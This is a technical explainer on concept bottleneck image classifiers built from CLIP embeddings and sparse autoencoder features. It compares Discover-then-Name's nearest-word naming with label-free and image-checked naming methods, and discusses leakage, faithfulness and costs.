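# Concept bottlenecks built from sparse autoencoder features of CLIP and named after discovery

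## Concept bottlenecks, CLIP and sparse autoencoders

A concept bottleneck model classifies an input, usually an image, in two stages. It first scores the input on a list of concepts with plain names, then predicts the class from those scores alone. The second stage is normally a weighted sum, so a person can see how much each concept contributed to a decision. Most builders choose the concepts before training, often with a language model's help, but they can also extract concepts from an existing network and name them afterwards. Both approaches usually rely on CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and text in a shared space. The second approach also needs a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits CLIP's output into parts.

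### Scores first, class second

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the design as f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into concept scores and f makes a prediction from those scores alone. They tested it on knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing to predict a grade for arthritis, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

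*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, gives a smaller example. The first stage of a model scores a photograph of a living room 0.6 for brightness, 0.8 for "indoor" and, mistakenly, 0.8 for "bed". Suppose, for illustration, that the weights on brightness, indoor and bed are 0.5, 1 and −1 for "living room" and 0, 1 and 1 for "bedroom". Living room then gets 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.3, bedroom gets 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and the model answers "bedroom". The terms in these sums explain the answer and show that the bed score caused the error. A user who sees that there is no bed can set that score to 0, which changes the totals to 1.1 and 0.8 and the answer to "living room" without retraining.

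Researchers call such a correction an intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing some of the model's wrong concept scores with the true values, and accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. They caution that there is no reason to expect sensible results from editing scores that do not track the real concepts.

In 2020, concept bottlenecks required someone to label the training images for every concept. The bird labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species.

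### How CLIP puts pictures and words in one space

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors, called embeddings, with the same number of dimensions. The standard way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the image and text encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch has about a billion possible image-text pairings, of which 32,768 are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers it for the others. The images have no hand-made labels, but texts that accompany photographs of lemons tend to contain the word "lemon", so the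 encoders learn to map those images and texts to similar directions.

CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, so a vector in its image space can be compared with a word. Radford and colleagues used this comparison to classify images without task-specific training. They embedded the picture and the name of each class, then picked the class with the highest cosine similarity. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, this method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled pictures. The loss depends only on how a true caption scores relative to the other captions in its batch, so when similarity is used to name a vector, the scores rank candidate names against one another but don't measure absolute fit.

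### The usual order, without labels

CLIP made it possible to build concept bottlenecks without human concept labels. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) does this in four steps, and many later bottlenecks follow the same order.

They first ask GPT-3, a language model, to list the most important traits for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then remove phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates and concepts that activate CLIP only weakly on every training image. They also remove concepts too similar to a class name, because saying that a model recognised a cat by the concept "cat" doesn't explain its prediction.

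Next, CLIP scores every training image on every surviving concept by multiplying the image's embedding with the concept's text embedding. The scores form a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept.

The third step trains the concept layer, a linear layer with one unit per concept, on top of a backbone network. The backbone need not be CLIP; for the birds, it was a ResNet-18 already trained to classify bird species. Oikarinen and colleagues adjust the layer's weights so that each unit's responses across the training images match its concept's column in CLIP's table. Their similarity measure cubes the values first, so the images with the strongest responses count most. They drop any unit that scores below 0.45 on held-out images.

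Last comes the classifier, a linear layer from concepts to classes. A penalty drives most of its weights to zero and leaves 25 to 35 per class, few enough to read. On ImageNet the whole procedure gave 4,505 concepts and 71.95% accuracy. The same backbone reached 76.13% with no bottleneck, and 74.35% with an equally sparse classifier directly on its outputs. (A linear classifier that works straight from the embeddings, with no concepts in between, goes by the name of linear probe, and it is the usual reference for what a bottleneck costs.)

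The resulting weights look sensible. "Citrus fruit" contributes to both the orange and lemon classes, while the colours orange and yellow distinguish them. In one case, the model misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, and changing the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 corrected the prediction.

This scheme trains the unit for "a red head" to match CLIP's scores for that concept, and nobody checks whether the pictures actually show one. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore expect their method to do worse where CLIP is weak, as on medical images, for which they still recommend human labels where these exist. Concepts that someone writes down before training, as here, are proposed concepts, while discovered concepts come from a trained model's representations and are named afterwards.

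### Why single units mislead

Looking for concepts in a network's individual units mostly fails, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such units polysemantic. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Another, in a vision model, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

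In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) take up an explanation from earlier work for why single units are hard to interpret: a layer may learn more distinct patterns than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, a layer of two units can represent five concepts by giving each its own direction in the plane, 72 degrees apart. The first unit's activation is then 1.00 for the first concept, 0.31 for the second and fifth, and −0.81 for the third and fourth. This unit is hard to interpret on its own, but the two units together identify the concept without error if only one concept is present at a time. Real images contain several things at once, so some interference is unavoidable, but it stays small because most concepts are absent from most images.

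CLIP's training objective is a further reason to distrust single coordinates, because it doesn't tie concepts to them. Rotating all image and text embeddings in the same way leaves every cosine similarity, and therefore the training loss, unchanged.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a way of finding the directions without relying on the coordinates. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a small language model, and according to Anthropic's summary of that work a layer of 512 neurons came apart into more than 4,000 features. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, carried the set-up over to CLIP's image embeddings. The network consists of two linear maps with a simple filter between them:

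z = ReLU(W_E a + b)

â = W_D z

The input a is an embedding. For each hidden unit, the encoder W_E measures how far a points in that unit's direction. The bias b, which Rao and colleagues leave out of their printed formula, adds a constant to each result, and a negative constant works as a threshold. The ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, so a unit is either off or on by some positive amount, called its activation. Each hidden unit is a feature, the candidate concept. The decoder W_D holds a dictionary vector for each feature. It multiplies these vectors by their activations and adds them up to produce â, an attempted copy of a. There are many more features than embedding dimensions. Rao and colleagues used 8,192 features for a version of CLIP whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers.

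The example of five concepts in a plane shows why the autoencoder needs a bias. With five features, one per direction, an embedding that contains only the first concept gives 1.00 on the first feature and 0.31 on each of its two neighbours before the bias is added. A bias just below −0.31 makes the neighbours negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. Only the first feature stays active, whereas the two raw units gave a mixture. Larger encoder weights make up for the activation the first feature loses.

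Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖â − a‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the copy and the original. Without it, the loss would be lowest with every hidden unit switched off. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the activations multiplied by a constant λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild every embedding perfectly without separating any concepts, by using two hidden units for each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. With the penalty, rebuilding an embedding from a few features that fit it well gives a lower loss.

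Rao and colleagues found a tradeoff between the two terms, with a larger λ giving fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. They tried five values from 0.00003 to 0.003 and chose the smallest for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Training needs many images but no labels, and they used CC3M, a collection of pictures from the web. Neither term measures whether a feature is meaningful, and Rao and colleagues say that sparsity does not guarantee features a person would recognise. They looked at the images and found that many of their features were recognisable.

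### Leakage

Leakage is class information that passes through the concept scores but has nothing to do with what the concepts mean. Suppose the score for "yellow wings" is 0.91 for one yellow-winged species and 0.94 for another, for some reason unrelated to colour. Both scores indicate yellow wings, but a classifier can still use the difference to tell the species apart, and "yellow wings" is then a false explanation of its decision. Knab and colleagues report that continuous scores leak more readily than yes-or-no ones, and that training the two stages together can cause leakage. An incomplete set of concepts can also cause it, since information that no concept covers may end up in the scores of the existing concepts.

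Leakage is hard to detect from error rates, as the bird results of Koh and colleagues show. When the first stage learned from the concept labels alone, the model got about 24% of species wrong. Training both stages together reduced this to 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training lets the concept scores adapt to the task, which could introduce leakage. Errors on the concepts themselves did not rise (3.1%, against 3.4% without joint training), but this is only weak evidence against leakage, because a concept prediction counts as correct when it falls on the right side of yes or no, whatever its exact value. Sparse autoencoder activations are also continuous, so they could leak information in the same way.

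### Two things people mean by "faithful"

Papers on concept bottlenecks often call explanations faithful or unfaithful, but they mean different things by it. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) calls explanations unfaithful when concept activations do not correspond to what the concepts mean. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues had made a similar complaint in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), after tracing trained concepts back to the input and finding nothing meaningful there. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, has a different concern. It proposes a way to convert any existing image classifier into a bottleneck and claims that the conversion preserves the classifier's own reasoning.

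Name accuracy is how well a concept's name describes the images that activate it. Faithfulness to the model is how closely the concept reflects what the underlying network represents and uses.

A concept can be part of how CLIP represents images and still have an inaccurate name. Rao and colleagues found features that respond to bridges, and their procedure, which picks names from a fixed vocabulary, called them "bridge". When they removed that word from the vocabulary, the procedure named the features "prague" and "lisbon", cities that both have a famous bridge. The new names were inaccurate, but the features still responded to the same pictures and added the same vectors to the reconstruction, so they were as much a part of how CLIP represents images as before.

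Proposed concepts can fail in the opposite way. The "red head" unit in the bird model of Oikarinen and colleagues might identify red heads correctly in nearly every photograph, since it was trained to match CLIP on that concept. But the ResNet-18 underneath could already tell birds apart before anyone listed "a red head" as a concept, and fitting the unit doesn't test whether the network used red heads to do so.

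## The case for discovering concepts first and naming them by the nearest word

Discover-then-Name, which Rao and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in Milan in October 2024, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in CLIP's image embeddings before anyone has chosen a classification task. It then names each feature using CLIP's text encoder, and finally trains a linear classifier on the named features. Oikarinen and colleagues had earlier chosen the names first and fitted the network to them, an approach that Rao and colleagues criticize in arguing for their own.

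### Concepts that no picture shows

When a language model lists concepts for a class, CLIP may not be able to detect them, and as Rao and colleagues point out, many are not visual. Their slides compare three bottlenecks on one photograph of a raft. The main reasons given by CDM, an earlier method that uses proposed concepts, are "young people" (9.04), "chlorinated water" (8.87), "a boat" (8.85) and "the water is hot to the touch" (8.69). The last of these can't be seen in a photograph, yet it counts almost as much as the boat. The model of Oikarinen and colleagues gives "a life jacket" and "a kayak", but also "fun". Discover-then-Name gives "tubing", "rapids", "canoeing", "waves" and "kayaking".

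The photograph is a hand-picked example, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. But the cause is general. CLIP returns a similarity score for any phrase and any picture, and no score means "cannot tell". Oikarinen and colleagues filter their concepts, but both of their checks against CLIP rely on CLIP's own scores.

A discovered concept can't fail in this way, because its activation is calculated from CLIP's embedding, and the feature would not exist if the embedding did not carry the information. In their slides, Rao and colleagues say that the usual approach "forces alignment to predefined concepts", while theirs "identifies concepts used by the model". *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* makes the point about predefined concepts more carefully. It describes concepts that people select as "plausible by construction", meaning that they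 agree with human intuition, but they need not match the factors that organise the data inside the model.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes how a fixed list of concepts guarantees that the model covers them but prevents anyone from finding new ones. A radiologist who needs a score for joint space narrowing can put it on the list. With discovered concepts, she can get that score only if the autoencoder found the concept.

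The other two arguments are that Discover-then-Name saves labour by needing no language model and only one concept layer for all tasks. Avoiding the language model probably saves less, since three questions about each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes come to only 3,000 short prompts. Reusing the concept layer saves more, because Oikarinen and colleagues have to choose concepts and train a new layer for every dataset.

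### Training the dictionary

The autoencoder works on the final output of CLIP's image encoder. Rao and colleagues computed these embeddings for the CC3M images in advance, without cropping or flipping, and trained for 200 passes through the dataset. They tried all 75 combinations of two, four or eight features per embedding dimension, five learning rates and the five values of λ. They compared these by how well CLIP could still classify ImageNet from the rebuilt embeddings, and for the ResNet-50 they chose eight features per dimension (8,192 in total) and a learning rate of 0.0005.

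One reason for using an autoencoder here is that it can find more features than there are dimensions. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find important directions in data, can return at most one direction per dimension, or 1,024 here. If CLIP represents more concepts than that by superposition, some principal components would have to mix them.

Some hidden units stop responding to any input during training, and each of these dead units is a wasted feature. Anthropic, which had the same problem in its language model, periodically checked for dead units and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Rao and colleagues adopted this set-up and resampled dead units every ten passes.

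Their slides also give a fuller formula than the paper does. In the notation used above it reads:

z = ReLU(W_E (a − d) + b)

â = W_D z + d

The new term d is a single learned vector that the autoencoder subtracts from every embedding before encoding and adds back after decoding. It can capture what all images have in common, so the dictionary vectors can describe how images differ.

### Naming a vector

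At this point each feature is only a number between 1 and 8,192. To name them, Rao and colleagues take the 20,000 most frequent English words as the vocabulary and pass each word through CLIP's text encoder. Each dictionary vector p then gets the word whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it:

name = arg max over words v of cos(p, T(v))

where T is the text encoder. This is nearest-word naming. It takes about 164 million cosine similarities, which is one multiplication of two matrices, and it involves no further training and no pictures. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adopts the step for this economy, in place of asking a language model to describe each feature.

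The equation Rao and colleagues give for naming concepts mistakenly uses "arg min", which would select the worst-fitting word in the vocabulary. Their text describes choosing the closest word, and a caption refers to the highest cosine similarity. They repeated the misprint in an account of the method in January 2026. Anyone who reimplements the method from the formula alone will get the wrong names.

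Why should the nearest word describe the feature? Take a word's embedding t, scaled to length 1, and compare it with the rebuilt image embedding â by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up, the operation written with a dot:

â · t = d · t + z₁ (p₁ · t) + z₂ (p₂ · t) + …

Each active feature adds a term to an image's score for a word, equal to the feature's activation times the match between its dictionary vector and the word. A feature's nearest word is therefore the one for which this term grows fastest as the feature becomes more active. If switching a feature on moves an image towards "fog" more than towards any of the other 19,999 words, "fog" is a reasonable name for what the feature adds.

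Rao and colleagues reason that if the autoencoder really splits an image into concepts, each dictionary vector should resemble the embedding of a word that CLIP expects to find in the caption. They were surprised by how well this worked, since the autoencoder is trained without text. They also describe naming as equivalent to rebuilding an embedding that contains only the concept being named. With the formula from their slides this is not quite exact, because such an embedding would be d plus a multiple of p, while naming uses p alone. Leaving d out looks like the better choice, since d is the same for every feature and would pull all the names towards the same few words.

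The procedure gives every feature exactly one word, even when no word fits, and several features can get the same word. In the slides, the nine concepts that contribute most to the class "crosswalk" include "intersection" twice.

### Why the decoder supplies the name

Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_E) and a dictionary vector (a column of W_D), and either could in principle be used to name it. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* calls them the detection direction and the representation direction, and explains why they differ whenever features are not perpendicular to one another.

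Suppose the features "street" and "intersection" have dictionary vectors 60 degrees apart, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). A picture with an activation of 2 on "street" and 1 on "intersection" has the embedding (2.5, 0.87). Its dot product with the street vector is 2.5, which is too high because the intersection vector points partly in the same direction. The encoder can recover the correct value with (1, −0.58), a vector perpendicular to the intersection vector: 2.5 − 0.58 × 0.87 = 2.0. But this encoder vector points 30 degrees away from the street vector, on the side opposite "intersection". If the embedding of another word, say "corridor", lay 40 degrees from the street vector on that side, the encoder vector would be closer to "corridor" than to "street", with cosines of 0.98 and 0.87. The dictionary vector would still be closer to "street", with cosines of 1.00 for "street" and 0.77 for "corridor".

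The encoder vector contains a correction for the feature's neighbours, so a word close to it would describe the concept and the correction together. In the replication on a small language model, the median cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. The figure may differ for CLIP, but the same geometry causes the difference there.

A name taken from the decoder describes what a feature adds to an embedding, but it may not describe when the feature is active, which the encoder alone determines. Anthropic holds that people should be able to interpret both when a good feature is active and what effects it has downstream, and that the two interpretations should agree. Discover-then-Name assumes that they agree. The final classifier multiplies the activations by weights and never uses the decoder, so an explanation pairs a number from the encoder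 with a name from the decoder.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes, in small artificial examples, how a feature can seem to track a concept but stay off for some cases of it, because a more specific feature has absorbed its direction. In CLIP, this might mean that a "dog" feature is off for pictures of dalmatians, since a "dalmatian" feature already adds everything that makes a picture look like a dog. The name "dog" would be correct, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that there was no dog in the picture because the feature was off. Forcing the encoder and decoder to share their weights removes the problem in the toy models, but Rao and colleagues use separate weights for the two.

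### From activations to an explanation

Once the features have names, Rao and colleagues freeze the encoder and treat its 8,192 activations as concept scores. For each dataset they train a linear classifier on these scores, with a loss that adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the usual penalty for wrong predictions:

L = CE + λ₂ ‖ω‖₁

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability, and ω stands for all the weights. The values tried for λ₂ were 0, 0.1 and 1. The classifier has no constant term, so a class's score is exactly the sum of its concept contributions, each an activation times a weight.

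Their published example is a photograph that the model correctly labels "crosswalk". The four strongest contributions are:

| Concept | Contribution to "crosswalk" |
|---|---|
| street | +1.26 |
| intersection | +0.75 |
| chinatown | +0.70 |
| sunlight | +0.48 |

The activations behind these numbers are small. Rao and colleagues report activations of 0.09 for "colourful", 0.06 for "spheres" and 0.09 for "fence" in another photograph, of a ball pit. If "street" had an activation of 0.09 in the crosswalk photograph, its weight for "crosswalk" would need to be 14 to give 1.26.

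A feature that is off contributes nothing to any class, so every concept in the list names a feature that was active on this photograph. A bottleneck built on CLIP similarities, like the one that listed hot water as a reason for the raft prediction, instead scores every concept on every image.

"Street" and "intersection" are unsurprising, but "chinatown" is more informative if read literally. It means that a feature was active whose dictionary vector is closer to the word "chinatown" than to any other word in the vocabulary, and that its activity was strong enough evidence for "crosswalk" in the training pictures to get a positive weight. The photograph may not have been taken in a Chinatown. The feature might respond to crowded shop signs, or to a kind of dense city street that captions often place there. The top nine concepts for the class as a whole also include the place names "aix",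 "williamsburg", "ny", "broadway" and "vail". Captions on the web often mention where a picture was taken, which would explain why CLIP associates the look of a street with the name of a town. Rao and colleagues similarly interpret "alps" and "everest" in the explanation of a glacier as a sign that the decision depends partly on what a scene looks like.

The line is still useful to someone checking the model. "Chinatown" makes up 0.70 of the four contributions' total of 3.19, more than a fifth, so a reader can ask whether the classifier does worse on crosswalks in places that look different, such as a village. That question might never come up with concepts proposed in advance. The slides use "intersection", "street" and "stripes" to illustrate a language model's answer about crosswalks, and it is hard to imagine such a list including "chinatown". "Stripes" is not among the four strongest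 contributions, although painted stripes define a crosswalk and Rao and colleagues show a feature with that name elsewhere. The model seems to have relied more on the surroundings than on the stripes.

These explanations can also account for errors. In one ImageNet photograph of a water jug and a lemon, the model predicts "lemon" instead of "water jug", and the strongest concepts are "yellow", "fruits" and "balloons". But when it mistakes an indoor bus station for an airport terminal, one of the top concepts is "plane", although there is no plane in the picture. Rao and colleagues suspect that CLIP learned to associate planes with such halls, in which case the autoencoder has inherited the association. Such a feature is detectable in the sense of their argument, but it is active for the wrong reason.

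All these readings depend on the names being accurate. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a slender and brightly coloured bird, the slides list "gentoo" (a penguin) first, at +3.44, ahead of "parrot" and "sparrow". "Arabidopsis", a small weed that plant geneticists study, contributes +0.77. Rao and colleagues asked people to rate a sample of the names and compared some with labelled attributes, with fairly good results. But in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) found many active features that did not match their names.

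### One dictionary for several tasks

The features and their names do not depend on the classes, so a new task requires training only a new set of weights. Rao and colleagues did this for ImageNet, Places365 (365 kinds of scene), and CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small images in 10 and 100 classes). The ImageNet classifier has about 8.2 million weights and the CIFAR10 classifier about 82,000, and both take the same 8,192 activations as input. Rao and colleagues report accuracy close to that of a linear probe on most of these datasets.

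The argument requires a feature to mean the same thing on pictures unlike those in CC3M. As visual evidence, Rao and colleagues looked up the images that most activate some of the features in each of the four datasets. The "asleep" feature activates most on sleeping animals of different species, and "turquoise", "fog" and "sunglasses" are about as consistent. They chose features whose dictionary vectors lie close to their names, so these examples are better than typical.

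CIFAR10 is a harder test because its ten classes include few of the things the dictionary covers. The CIFAR10 images that most strongly activate the feature named "tower" include the head of an ostrich and an aeroplane, both seen from the front, and those for "pupil" include sunflowers and a wheel. Rao and colleagues take this as further evidence that the features capture meaningful visual properties, since the images do share a shape with towers and pupils. That is fair as a description of the features, but the names may mislead someone reading an explanation. A contribution from "tower" on a small picture may only mean that it contains something tall and narrow, and the explanation would show the same word if the picture contained a real tower.

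The dictionary also has gaps. Rao and colleagues found no features as fine as the parts of a bird's body, the level of detail that Koh and colleagues used to tell 200 species apart. They attribute this to the nature and modest size of CC3M. A task that depends on such details would need another dictionary, so a single concept layer would not serve every task. Rao and colleagues propose a "foundational" autoencoder with hundreds of thousands or millions of features, trained on as much data as CLIP itself, but in January 2026 they still described it as future work. Some evidence suggests that more data would help. Anthropic trained autoencoders on 8 billion data points from a very small language model and found that more data made the features sharper, whereas CC3M has only about three million pictures.

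The vocabulary is general in the same way, and replacing it takes little compute. For example, renaming all 8,192 features from a medical word list would mean repeating one matrix multiplication and, as with the bridge features, would change only the names.

### What the argument takes for granted

Nearest-word naming assumes that CLIP uses similar directions for a thing in a picture and for the word that describes it. CLIP's training encourages this but doesn't guarantee it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard sparse autoencoders trained on image and text embeddings together tend to form a split dictionary, in which some features respond only to images and others only to text, even when the two mean the same thing. Rao and colleagues train on images alone, so all their features are image features, and whether a matching word lies near them depends on how well CLIP aligns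 images with text.

*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) argues that naming "relies crucially on having a multimodal dictionary", one whose features serve both images and texts. Its evidence comes from a classifier that detects blonde hair in celebrity photographs. The analysis measures how far the classifier's weight vector points along each dictionary vector, then takes the names of the vectors with the largest values. This method picked out the concepts that matter for the task much less successfully with an ordinary sparse autoencoder than with one trained to share features between images and texts. The paper attributes this to a failure in the naming step, which is plausible, though a poorer set of features could give the same result.

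Nearest-word naming can still work when there is a gap between image and word vectors, because it only ranks words against one another. If the gap lowered every word's cosine similarity equally, the ranking would stay the same. But if the gap is wider for some words than for others, a word can rank first because it lies closer to the images in general, even if it doesn't best match the concept.

The vocabulary must also contain the name. If a feature responds to a combination that takes a phrase to describe, such as a tree standing in a field, the best single word can only name part of it or something associated with it.

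Even if the concepts are already in the model, an autoencoder can find only those its design allows. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* shows that different types of sparse autoencoder assume different arrangements of concepts, and that none is guaranteed to uncover every concept a model relies on. The features that Rao and colleagues found are thus at most a selection of the model's concepts, and another design might find different ones in the same embeddings.

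It is also not settled that features are parts of the model. Anthropic, whose method this is, leaves open whether networks are in some sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", although its results lean towards the former. It preferred a simple autoencoder to stronger methods of decomposition because a strong enough method might extract features that the model itself cannot read. This question is awkward for CLIP because the embedding is the final output of its image encoder. No later layer reads a feature, and CLIP itself uses the embedding for comparison with texts. Features are detectable in the embedding because of how the autoencoder works, but the slides' claim that CLIP uses them needs separate evidence.

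## The case for checking every name against images

Discover-then-Name names each feature without looking at any images. Several research groups accept its first step, finding concepts inside a trained network, but don't trust the nearest word to describe them. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) write that a concept name "is only a hypothesis", and that such hypotheses are often hard to confirm. They therefore use a multimodal language model to name each feature from images. The same model then labels more images for the named concept, and they train a new concept layer on those labels.

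De Santis and colleagues' examples show why they worry about naming features after the nearest word. Discover-then-Name mistook a great grey shrike, a grey bird with a black stripe through the eye, for a scissor-tailed flycatcher, and its top five concepts were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". It classified a picture of a melanoma correctly, but the explanation was almost entirely "magnesium" and "ted". De Santis and colleagues picked these two pictures for display, and both are unlike most of the web photographs on which Rao and colleagues trained their autoencoder. For a wedding photograph from ImageNet, the same method gave the sensible concepts "bridal" and "couple", followed by "bejing".

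### Naming a feature from its pictures

De Santis and colleagues' method, Mechanistic CBM (concept bottleneck model), can start from any trained image classifier, whereas Discover-then-Name needs CLIP. They used a ResNet-18 for birds and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a set of skin lesion photographs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the vector that the classifier passes to its last layer, using the task's own training images.

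The dictionaries are small. The one for birds has 512 features, the same as the number of dimensions in its backbone's output, and the one for ImageNet has 8,192, four times the number in its backbone's output. De Santis and colleagues never go above that ratio of four because every feature costs money at a later stage. Anthropic went up to a ratio of 256 for its language model.

They then remove the features that are never or rarely active. To decide where to stop, they feed the rebuilt vector â to the backbone's own last layer and check how much worse it classifies:

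recovered loss = 1 − (L(â) − L(a)) / (L(0) − L(a))

L(a) is the cross-entropy loss with the original vector, L(â) the loss with the rebuilt one, and L(0) the loss with a vector of all zeros. If the three were 1.0, 1.1 and 7.0, the recovered loss would be 1 − 0.1/6, or about 98%. De Santis and colleagues choose a cutoff that lowers the recovered loss by at most about one percentage point. On ImageNet it fell from 97.74% to 97.63%, so the discarded features had contributed almost nothing to the classifier's performance.

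GPT-4.1, a multimodal model from OpenAI, names the features that remain. For each feature, the model receives ten images that activate it most, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the inactive images are random, and half are the ones most similar to the active images. The similar ones matter most for fine distinctions. If a feature responds to red beaks, random images would be consistent with the name "bird", but images of birds with other beaks would rule it out. The prompt forbids class names, and the model has to try again if it uses one.

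Finally, De Santis and colleagues merge names that mean the same thing. They embed each name with a text model and merge any two whose cosine similarity is above 0.98. After removal and merging, 278 concepts remain for the birds, 73 for the skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

Naming concepts from images produces phrases rather than the single words that nearest-word naming gives. For the shrike, the strongest concepts are "black mask across eyes" (+4.64), "gray body with white underparts" (+1.75) and "white wingbars on gray wings" (+1.6), and a birdwatcher could check each one. But names taken from images can also be wrong. Some concepts for ordinary moles mention skin tone, and De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting of the skin around the mole.

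### Labelling images and training a new layer

Discover-then-Name would now use the activations as concept scores. De Santis and colleagues don't, because the names are still guesses. Instead, they ask GPT-4.1 whether each concept is present in about 1,000 images and train a new concept layer on the answers.

Half of the images for a concept strongly activate its feature. These come from the top 5% of the feature's activations, or are the 500 strongest if the top 5% contains fewer than 500. The other half don't activate the feature, but half of these resemble the images that do. Both halves are spread across the classes so that a concept doesn't become a stand-in for one class. GPT-4.1 receives the images in grids of 25, along with the concept's name and a second grid of the 25 images that activate the feature most, and marks whether the concept is present in each image of the first grid.

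The new layer is linear and has one unit per concept. It takes the frozen backbone's output and gives a probability p that the concept is present. Training minimises the average, over all labelled pairs of image and concept, of

−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 if GPT-4.1 marked the concept as present and 0 if it marked it as absent. Pairs without a label don't count, and on ImageNet, with 1.3 million training images, that is nearly all of them. A sparse linear classifier from concepts to classes follows, much like the one in Oikarinen and colleagues' model.

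De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with the human attribute labels that come with the bird photographs, using 7,325 images. Given only the concept's name, GPT-4.1 agreed with the humans on 65.9% of them. Adding the grid of reference images raised this to 69.5%, and showing the pictures one at a time raised it to 74.0%. These figures are low for yes-or-no questions. Some of the disagreements must be human mistakes, since Koh and colleagues found these labels very noisy, but nobody knows how many.

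De Santis and colleagues showed pictures in grids because showing one at a time would have raised the cost of the ImageNet labels from $370 to $9,250. Labelling each concept costs 14 cents and takes about two minutes, and naming it costs another 2 cents. At the same rates, labelling and naming the 8,192 features that Rao and colleagues found in CLIP would cost about $1,300 and take eleven days, whereas nearest-word naming needs one matrix multiplication.

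The method also depends heavily on the model that does the naming. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the open-source InternVL3.5, the names became more generic, so more of them merged, leaving 1,768 concepts for ImageNet instead of 2,648. They also scored how well the new layer's outputs separate test images where a concept is labelled present from those where it is labelled absent. The average for the birds was 90% with GPT-4.1 and 74% with InternVL3.5, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Each model supplied its own test labels, so, as they point out, even the 90% shows only that the concepts are consistent and learnable.

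### Rebuilding the image from phrases

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, January 2026) introduces PCBM-ReD, a pipeline that returns to CLIP. It also trains a sparse autoencoder on each task's own images and takes the 20 images that activate each feature most.

A multimodal model, Llama 3.2, describes the images one at a time. For birds, it is prompted first for the species and all the visual features that lead to the answer, and then for a summary of the bird's appearance without the species name. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that never sees the pictures, reads the 20 summaries and proposes ten concepts that the feature might detect. It then scores each candidate from 1 to 10. The prompt specifies concepts that people can see in a picture and that help to tell the classes apart, and it includes a warning against shortcuts such as an unrelated background. Only candidates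 that score above 6 are kept.

The remaining phrases still overlap, so Gong and colleagues select a smaller set. They embed each phrase with CLIP's text encoder, then use a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the phrase that most reduces the error in rebuilding a sample of image embeddings as weighted sums of the chosen phrases' embeddings. The algorithm skips any phrase whose embedding is already a combination of the embeddings in the set.

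In the finished bottleneck, the concept scores of an image are the weights in such a sum:

a = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + ε

Here a is the image's embedding, each c is the text embedding of a phrase, and ε is the part of a that the phrases don't capture. The model discards ε and applies a linear classifier to the rest. The score for a class is again a sum over concepts, where each term is the image's weight for a phrase times the classifier's response to that phrase's embedding.

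By this point, the method no longer uses the autoencoder's features. They helped to decide which phrases to consider, but the scores come from text embeddings, and nothing in the procedure makes a phrase's weight match the activation of the feature that suggested it. The features contribute only a vocabulary suited to the encoder. That has some value, since accuracy fell when Gong and colleagues took the phrases from a different image encoder than the one used for classification.

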